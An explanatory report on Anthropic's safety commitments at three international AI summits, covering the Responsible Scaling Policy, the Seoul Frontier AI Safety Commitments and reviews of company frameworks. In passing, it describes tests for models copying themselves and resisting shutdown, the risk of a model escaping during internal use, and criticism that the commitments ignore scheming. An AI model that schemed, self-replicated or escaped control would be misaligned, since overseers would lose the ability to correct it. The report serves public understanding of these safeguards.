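# Anthropic's commitments at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

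## The first summit at Bletchley Park and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company founded in 2021 that develops the Claude family of large language models. It took part in all three international AI summits that governments held between 2023 and 2025. Britain hosted the first on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies promised there to publish safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. France hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration.

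The Bletchley summit was about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. What counts as frontier AI therefore changes whenever a company builds a better model. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, said in the UK Government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that the summit focused on these models because they were the most capable, and more capable systems could bring more risk. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who convened the summit, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK Government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* covers the appointment.

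Anthropic's commitments at Bletchley were voluntary, meaning they were public promises that no law enforced. By contrast, a treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a law binds everyone it covers and is enforced by courts and regulators. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks its reputation and perhaps the loyalty of its staff, and it can usually rewrite the commitment without anyone's permission.

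The Bletchley Declaration, the best-known document from the summit, is a political statement signed by states. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) shows that companies, academics and civil society groups joined the first day's discussions, but the "countries attending" agreed the text, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) counted 28 of them, including China. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, as quoted in TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit*. In a passage highlighted by a blog post, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the states assigned companies with unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged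 them to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration did not commit any company to anything. Anthropic made its own promises in a written reply to the British government, in a speech by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and in the policy that both of them described.

### The reply to the British government

In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies. Anthropic replied in a letter of 5 October and also published the contents online as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The government released six companies' replies on 27 October, five days before the summit, and a seventh company, Inflection, joined the list late. The government also released its own catalogue of good practices with the replies, which it said was a point of reference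 and not policy that anyone had to enact.

The request covered nine areas, which the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains in a line each. The first two were responsible capability scaling, a framework for managing risk as models grow more capable, and model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to learn what harm it can do. The government also asked about model reporting and information sharing, a structure for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and security controls, including protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would need to run a copy). The remaining areas were identifying AI-generated material, researching the risks of AI, preventing and monitoring misuse, and controlling and auditing training data.

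Anthropic's most definite answer concerned scaling, which it defined as making systems more capable through either more computing power or better algorithms. *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights a commitment in the company's new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause scaling, or delay the release of new models, whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally, so the commitment did not depend on competitors making the same one. The company also argued that such a rule could speed up safety work, because a developer that may not train its next model until it has solved a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it, and can use its strongest existing model to help. Anthropic hoped that if other leading developers adopted the same standard, they would compete to solve safety problems,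 in what it called a "race to the top".

Anthropic's answer on testing mostly described work already done. According to its *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested the company's systems for the ability to accumulate resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. Stanford University's HELM project had benchmarked its models, and an outside contractor had examined one for misuse relevant to national security. Anthropic asked for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, so that government could do more of this testing. It also conceded that robust evaluations were very hard to build. This difficulty matters for the scaling policy because rules that take effect when a model has a dangerous capability depend on reliable tests for that capability.

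The rest of Anthropic's reply was less detailed. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, the company promised to publish a model card, a document on a model's purpose, limits and performance, with every future release. It offered nothing on sharing information with governments, although the British request gave government visibility as one of its purposes. *Security controls including securing model weights* is three short paragraphs long, and the last refers the reader to a blog post. *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* was more substantial. Anthropic was piloting a process with other AI labs for sharing information about risks and fixes, modelled on the way software firms disclose security flaws, and it committed to share what it learned with governments. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* described a staff team that combined automatic flags with human review, and Anthropic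 said that it passed sufficiently worrying cases to the authorities or to other labs. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* mentioned a programme that had given selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022, before the model was on sale.

The European Union has since legislated on one of the nine areas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that Anthropic was marking Claude's text to meet Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated content. Anthropic describes the mark on its support pages as an imperceptible pattern in the text itself. The mark may be undetectable in short or heavily rewritten passages.

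### What reviewers made of the replies

Within days, fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, scored the first six replies against the 42 practices in the government's catalogue. They gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Anthropic did well largely because it was the only company that had already published a scaling policy. OpenAI was still writing one, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. Most of the points Anthropic lost were on training data, where it seems to have misread a question about all training data as one about its users' data. The researchers also wanted it to share more with external auditors and governments.

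These percentages measure how closely a company's text matched a checklist that weighted every practice equally. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too vaguely. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival, wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that none of the policies came close to adequate. He gave every company an F, though some a higher F than others. He ranked Anthropic's policy first, with OpenAI's close behind, mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the more dangerous future models more seriously. His colleague Matthew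 Gray, who had read the companies' replies more closely, rated the two about equal. Gray found Anthropic "aspirational about security" because it could point only to its advocacy of stronger controls, whereas older technology companies had decades of practice.

Soares objected mainly that these policies let developers keep building stronger systems by default, with the most careful of them naming only vague conditions under which they would stop. He wanted companies to stop by default and continue only if they could show a pressing need. He thought any step towards smarter-than-human AI carried unacceptable risk, and on that view a conditional pause is far too weak. Anthropic considered the models of 2023 mostly harmless, which makes it reasonable to wait for warning signs, provided the tests detect them in time.

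Soares also complained that the government had asked companies to describe their own precautions but had not asked for independent assessments of risk, and this complaint holds on either view. He proposed a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company was, so that nobody had to take the companies' word for it. Gray similarly found little to evaluate in the replies unless a company gave an obviously bad answer, and he thought a real judgment would need the companies' track records. *Responsible Scaling*, a later comparison by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) of Anthropic's policy with the British guidance, called for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

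### Amodei's remarks and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Amodei began his speech at the summit on 1 November by saying that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold a year and that models would predictably improve with it. But nobody could tell in advance, he said, when a model would acquire a particular skill, such as helping to make biological weapons. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket engine. A company in that position has to check its products often and decide beforehand what it will do about the results. The RSP, which Anthropic had published on 19 September, was meant to provide for both. ARC had first suggested policies of this type, and Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one.

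Under the policy, if a model turns out to have certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic must hold back its release and stop training anything stronger until it has put the matching safeguards in place. The capabilities and safeguards are grouped into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

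| Level | Models at this level | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Little or no risk of catastrophe: a chess program, or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine; Claude 2 and its rivals in 2023 | Model cards, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, outside red teaming, security against opportunistic thieves |
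| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level ability to act autonomously | Much stronger security for the weights; no release until expert red teaming finds no risk of catastrophe |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined; roughly, near-human autonomy, or the world's main source of a serious security threat such as bioweapons | Not yet defined; probably an "affirmative case" that the model is safe |

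The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) limited these rules to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic left bias, misinformation and privacy to its other work. The policy also separated the dangers of using a model from those of merely possessing one. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, or it could escape during internal use, so some ASL-3 safeguards had to be ready before training and others only before release.

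A model could reach ASL-3 through its potential for misuse or its autonomy. It met the misuse threshold if access to it would make a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than it already was with search engines and textbooks. It met the autonomy threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that it would need to master in order to copy itself and survive without human help. Succeeding once in ten tries counted as passing a task. For both thresholds, Anthropic considered what a model could do after further training at less than 1% of the original cost. A thief could remove a model's trained refusals for less than that, so Anthropic disregarded refusals when deciding a model's level.

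Amodei said the ASL-3 safeguards must prevent criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, and must make theft require significant effort even for a state. The deployed model must also never give out information that adds to the danger from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, even when world experts in those fields and AI engineers work together to extract it. Amodei admitted that this would take research breakthroughs. "Never" is an unusually strong word for a company to use about a language model, and it makes the requirement easy to check, because a single successful extraction by a red team would show that the model doesn't meet it.

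Anthropic also promised to test at regular intervals as the computing power behind a model grew, so that it would not create a dangerous capability without noticing. The policy required tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms. At the eightfold annual growth that Amodei cited, hardware alone would require tests about every eight months.

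When a model crossed a test threshold, training could continue only if the next level's security measures were already in force. Otherwise Anthropic would pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Otherwise training would remain paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If a model turned out to have passed the next level already, staff would immediately lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. These commitments were much more specific than anything else in the nine-area reply, though Anthropic itself would decide whether a test had been too cautious.

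Two of the promises are precise enough to check against later events. Anthropic would neither deploy a model with dangerous capabilities nor scale further until the matching safeguards were in place, and ASL-4, in Amodei's words, "must be rigorously defined by the time ASL-3 is reached". One passage of Anthropic's written policy had set a stricter deadline for the second promise, requiring the company to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, meaning before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests were triggered. Another passage gives the deadline only as "by the time we reach ASL-3". These deadlines can differ in practice, since a model may cross a threshold in the laboratory well before its release.

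In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic measured danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, and ruled out treating a model as safer because competitors' models were already just as dangerous. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Amodei pointed to the company's own structure for enforcement. The RSP was a formal directive of Anthropic's board, which answered ultimately to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outside experts with no financial stake in the company. One officer was responsible for compliance and reported to the Trust, and a whistleblower policy would be in place before ASL-3. Amodei had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and a co-founder had spent half of theirs, which he presented as a signal to staff that the leadership was serious. Teams that missed an RSP deadline would hold up training and product launches. These internal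 pressures were real, but the board could also change the policy by approving and publishing a new version, without the agreement of any regulator or outside auditor. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since, most heavily in February 2026.

Amodei said that policies like the RSP were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He argued that nobody yet knew how to turn a general worry about dangerous capabilities into workable tests and deadlines, and that companies could find out faster than legislators by trying. Other companies would improve on the first attempt, and governments could then use the best elements to build testing and auditing regimes "with accountability and oversight". He expected Anthropic's version to be wrong in places and did not want it copied into law. Anthropic made the same point four days later in its own account of the summit. The argument depends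 on governments taking the last step, and until they do, the rules bind Anthropic only for as long as it chooses.

### The session on safety testing

Governments took a small step in that direction on 2 November, when a narrower group met to discuss the testing of new models. The UK Government, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). It listed Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, but not China, which had signed the Declaration the day before. The companies it listed were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

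The central idea was that developers should no longer be the only ones to test their models. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations took place. These tests were to cover dangers to national security, public safety and society, and "should be conducted before and after" a model's deployment. Developers remained responsible for devising and running their own safety tests.

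The text is a chair's record of a discussion, with a list of those present, and almost every verb in it is noncommittal. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating and "acknowledged" a set of principles. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and will share results where they can do so safely and "appropriately". The group had a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. No company promised to hand over a model, and the text does not specify a notice period, the testers' level of access, or what happens if a model fails.

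The UK Government (2023) told the press that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing", and spoke of a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. This describes the direction fairly, but it makes the text sound more like a contract than it was.

As a practical result of the summit, Britain turned its taskforce into a new public body, the AI Safety Institute, whose first job was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. Its experts were already testing models privately, including Anthropic's, and Anthropic called this its most technically sophisticated work with a government so far. Access still depended on the company's consent, and in September 2026 ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described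 a release for which Anthropic had apparently not given that consent.

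## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments signed at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, Anthropic and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the others as Amazon, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework describing how it handles severe risks before the next summit, in France. Anthropic already had one in its RSP, which it had presented at Bletchley.

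### What the companies promised

The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered commitments grouped under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Commitment | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Companies manage their risks | I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
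| | II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, and check how close each model is to them |
| | III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold, and stop if safeguards cannot bring the risk below it |
| | V | Keep investing in the ability to do all of this |
| Companies are accountable | VI | Follow I to V, with internal oversight, assigned roles and enough resources |
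| Companies are open with outsiders | VII | Tell the public how the work is going, unless that would add to the risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive business information; share more with trusted bodies such as the home government |
| | VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

Commitments II and IV matter most. Under II, a company must state the threshold at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose that threshold and give specific examples. Under IV, it may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep it there, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which covers training as well as release.

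The commitments on openness are weaker. A company could satisfy VIII by explaining that outsiders play no part. How much VII requires depends on what a company considers too sensitive to publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists information companies could disclose before training a model, including the expected dates, the computing power, the predicted capabilities, and how many weeks the testers would have. Companies already hold this information, so compiling it would take little work. But training dates and computing power can reveal a company's costs and release plans to its rivals, and Belfield thought some details should go only to governments.

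### How strict the text is

Each company sets its own thresholds. It can base them on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or "other relevant risk factors", which could cover almost anything. Companies should take advice from trusted bodies, including their home governments "as appropriate". Another condition is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This counts against very vague thresholds but not very high ones. Two companies could therefore both keep commitment IV even if one released a model that the other would have withheld.

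Companies may also change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. Because this clause describes paragraphs I to VIII as the companies' "approaches" to meeting the three outcomes, a company could argue that it may revise even the promise to stop. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which a company may change its methods but not the promise itself. That reading seems closer to what governments announced.

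Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy. An entry from May 2025 records that Anthropic widened the group of company insiders whose thefts the ASL-3 security standard does not have to prevent. Publishing such an entry largely meets the condition on openness, even when the change loosens the policy. The ambiguity became more important in February 2026, when the release of version 3.0 of the RSP reopened the question of whether Anthropic's policy meets commitment IV.

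The commitments have no designated enforcer and no penalty for breaking them. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four large developers said to have agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department, for its article *AI Seoul Summit*, whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said in the UK government's press release that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

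*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of rules that have followed and that refer to the companies' frameworks. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Because these rules apply to what a company has written in its framework, a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

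### Anthropic's bioweapons rule under commitments I to IV

Suppose that in May 2024 Anthropic was training a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The first version of the RSP was still in force.

Commitment I covers risk assessment. Besides the tests tied to growth in effective compute, Anthropic had promised tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Staff would also forecast the model's abilities before training began. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the testing methods, which included question sets, attempts by experts to extract dangerous answers, and trials that compared people using the model with people using only a search engine. These measures went beyond what commitment I required, but they lacked independent checking. IAPS pointed out that the RSP provided for outside verification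 only at ASL-4, and recommended that it begin at ASL-3.

Commitment II required Anthropic to set a threshold, and it already had one for misuse. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. To turn this threshold into a bioweapons test, Anthropic planned to identify who might attempt an attack and how, determine which abilities would help them most, and test models for early signs of those abilities. But the 2023 policy did not include the tests, so readers could not tell how large an increase would count as substantial. The Claude 3 model card later gave specific ASL-3 limits for biology.

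IAPS's deeper objection was that Anthropic defined some of its thresholds relative to a baseline that nobody knows precisely. In Anthropic's tentative sketch of ASL-4, a model would reach that level when AI had become the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. IAPS took this to mean roughly as much risk from AI as from everything else. It cited research that put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 per year. Other industries set the maximum tolerable risk of an accident that kills a thousand or more people between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion per year. On those figures, Anthropic's threshold would allow at least a hundred times more risk than the most permissive of these industries. The figures are rough, but a numerical limit would at least have let outsiders argue about whether it was too high.

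The threshold was more concrete by the time of the Paris summit. METR quoted it in March 2025 as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic would compare what these people, given funding and up to a year, could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

The RSP already described the safeguards that commitment III covers. World-class experts would spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject trying to extract dangerous information. Automated classifiers would look for attempts at misuse, and Anthropic or its customers would keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Anthropic would also promptly fix any newly discovered jailbreak (a trick for bypassing a model's refusals) if it could enable a catastrophe. These safeguards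 were not ready in May 2024, when Anthropic was still developing the ASL-3 standard and about 8% of its employees worked on security or related areas. An unfinished plan was enough for commitment III, which requires only that a company explain how it will choose and apply its safeguards.

Commitment IV corresponds to the RSP's pause procedure. Anthropic designed its tests to give early warning, aiming for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Even if a model crossed the warning level just after one test, the next test would come after a fourfold increase, when compute could still grow by half before the model reached the dangerous level. This works only if effective compute predicts dangerous skills well. In May 2024 Anthropic said it still hoped to be able to predict precisely how much more capable its next models would be.

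The RSP also contained an exception for the actions of other developers, which commitment IV lacks. Anthropic could foresee substantially loosening its restrictions if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and if AI could help prevent it. The company would do so only in consultation with governments.

### How far the text follows Anthropic's policy

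Anthropic published its *Reflections* the day before the companies signed, saying it was sharing them ahead of the summit. The post restated the RSP as five commitments. The first three, on naming dangerous capabilities, testing for them and responding with stronger safeguards or a pause, closely match Seoul commitments I to IV.

By then, however, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks of this kind. Under its framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. Anthropic's levels instead depended on what a model could do without safeguards. The Seoul wording about risks that remain after mitigation fits both methods, and it leaves out the most distinctive parts of the RSP, such as the numbered levels and the fixed testing intervals.

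Signing therefore added little to Anthropic's existing commitments on thresholds or pauses. The main addition was the expectation that it would share details with its home government, the United States. IAPS had found that the RSP contained almost nothing about informing governments, although Anthropic wrote in its *Reflections* that it had submitted a report to the US Department of Commerce. The Seoul commitments were a bigger step for companies without a framework, and Anthropic had said it was eager to see more of them adopt one.

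### What the text leaves out

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, thought the agreement was about as good as it could be without binding every company to one specific policy. But he regretted that the text never mentions scheming, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers'. It also omits alignment (giving models the right aims) and control (safeguards that work even if alignment fails). The text doesn't mention companies' internal use of their own models either, which he thought might account for much of the danger, because developers may use those models to build the next generation of AI.

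The commitments allow companies to address these dangers but don't require it. Commitment I applies "across the AI lifecycle", and a company may define a threshold by any capability, including the ability to deceive. Google DeepMind's framework covers deceptive models, and even the first RSP extended its ASL-3 safeguards to internal use and included monitoring for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. But a company that considers only misuse by customers can still claim to have met the commitments, so the criticism holds. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that most companies' safeguards against losing control of a model were still little more than research plans.

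### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May Anthropic also joined a broader and much vaguer agreement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Fourteen companies signed it at first, including Adobe, Salesforce and several Korean firms, and Cisco joined in August. They promised to develop AI responsibly, invest in innovation and spread the benefits of AI fairly. Activities suggested in the pledge included internships, support for start-ups and services for vulnerable groups. The pledge recognises the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but has no risk thresholds, no promise to stop and no deadline of its own.

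### Who delivered by the deadline

Companies had until the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By then 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia had also signed, bringing the total to 20. Anthropic had replaced the first RSP with version 2.0 in October 2024, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. xAI's was a draft dated 20 February, ten days after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral is based in France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline. METR did not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which had published a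 framework for AI that runs on devices.

Some of the twelve frameworks omitted the central promises. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in eight, and conditions for halting development in seven. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. METR still counted twelve frameworks in its December 2025 update, and the same six companies were the only ones with all three. Even these frameworks contained escape clauses. Meta limited some of its security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

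The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, published a report card on the sixteen original signatories. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise, including Meta, which had published a framework. The reviewers assessed the quality of each policy as written and, where they had evidence, whether the company was following it. The Midas Project called the report card one opinionated assessment and advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. Its finding that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company is more informative than small differences in grade.

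Stelling and colleagues reached a similar ranking with a more detailed method. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic again came first, with 34%, while the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%, so companies could have improved their frameworks by borrowing from each other. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, a task close to what commitment II requires. The scores were low partly because the criteria were demanding, since the industries they came from have had decades to develop their methods.

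Both assessments relied mainly on what companies had written. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) assessed whether eight leading developers had put their frameworks into practice. It rated Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as "substantially implemented", based on the companies' own survey answers. It also credited Zhipu, by then called z.AI, with a published framework that METR's list does not include.

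## The Paris summit and Amodei's statement that it was a missed opportunity

France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called the first the AI Safety Summit. By "action", France mainly meant adopting AI and investing in it. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that the AI future would "not be won by handwringing about safety", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. The safety frameworks promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit, but companies presented them in hastily arranged hotel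 sessions away from the venue, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

The summit's declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has 60 signatories, made up of 58 states, including China, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Their priorities included wider access to AI, innovation without too much market concentration, jobs and the environment. One short paragraph covers safety. The signatories said the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the integrity of information. The text doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

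The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Amodei made a similar complaint the same week. In *The Paris AI Summit*, a commentary for Oxford University's AI ethics institute, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought Britain was also aligning itself with Washington.

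### Whether Anthropic signed anything

Anthropic seems to have made no new safety promise in Paris. The summit's declaration was for states and international bodies. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the company's safety practices alongside the voluntary commitments they relate to. The July 2026 version cites pledges from Seoul and New Delhi, but none from Paris.

More than 70 employers signed a pledge on trustworthy AI at work at the Paris summit, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). They promised to consult workers' representatives about AI, invest in training and protect employees' privacy. The French Ministry of Labour's *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance* (2025) has a placeholder in place of the signatories' logos, and Anthropic's hub doesn't mention the pledge.

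The closest Anthropic came to a Paris commitment was a pledge to report on its practices. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental economic organisation, announced that month that Anthropic and twelve other companies had pledged to submit reports under its first reporting framework, which is used to monitor how developers apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. Companies describe practices such as risk assessment and incident reporting in a comparable form. Brookings, an American think tank, dates the framework's launch to the Paris summit. The first reports were due by 15 April 2025. The pledge requires companies to describe what they do about risk, but doesn't require them to do more about it.

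### The forecast behind the statement

On the summit's second day, Anthropic published a short statement by Amodei. He thanked the French government, then called the meeting a "missed opportunity". He said three subjects should be at the top of the next summit's agenda: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its economic effects.

The urgency of all three rested on Amodei's written forecast that AI would be like a new state full of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. In a podcast interview quoted by Reece (2025), he said that people would look back on the summit in 2026 and 2027, and that some of its speakers were "going to look like fools".

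The early dates are hard to refute because Amodei qualified them with "possibly", so 2030 is the firm part of the prediction. He has since been more exact about what he meant. In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, he described a set of AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that can coordinate at superhuman speed, according to the transcript *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Four months later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such systems were likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer". That would be between mid-2027 and mid-2028, at or just beyond the late end of his original window.

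He also wrote that AI was by then producing most of the code at the major AI companies, four years after models could barely write one coherent line. By late 2026 models fitted his description in programming and in much of mathematics. "Most things" covers much more than those two fields, and there is no agreed test for it. Still, the forecast looks far less extravagant than it did in Paris, where the opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, according to RUSI. Being right about the speed of progress doesn't make Amodei right about what governments should do, and critics mostly attacked his priorities.

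### Democracies, chips and China

Amodei wanted democratic societies to lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it to "establish global military dominance". To that end, he asked governments to give much more attention to the AI supply chain, meaning chips, the machines that make them, and cybersecurity. He also wanted free societies to use AI to defend themselves.

This demand fits poorly with an international summit, because a government has little reason to discuss shared dangers at a meeting whose first agenda item is how to keep its country behind. China had signed the declarations at both Bletchley and Paris, and its presence was a large part of the meetings' value to people worried about losing control of AI. Zvi's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, which describes Paris as having turned into coordination against safety, counts China's inclusion among the reasons Bletchley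 had looked promising.

The best reply is that rivals can compete over a technology and still cooperate on the dangers it poses to both. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with it. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group uses AI to help make a biological weapon, or if a model escapes its developer's control. A country with a comfortable lead can also delay a dangerous model more easily than one whose competitor is a month behind. Amodei took a more open position in his 2026 essay than in his Paris statement. He proposed a coalition that would start with democracies and admit less like-minded countries once they met its standards, and wrote that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". The coalition would deny chips to countries that had not joined.

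This answers the charge that the two aims are incompatible, but not the question of where to pursue them. Amodei had asked for both on the agenda of a single summit, but in New Delhi governments separated them. The United States and China endorsed the same declaration, while on the sidelines India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) described the alliance as a way to counter Chinese AI efforts. Separating the aims in this way seems more workable than combining them as Amodei proposed.

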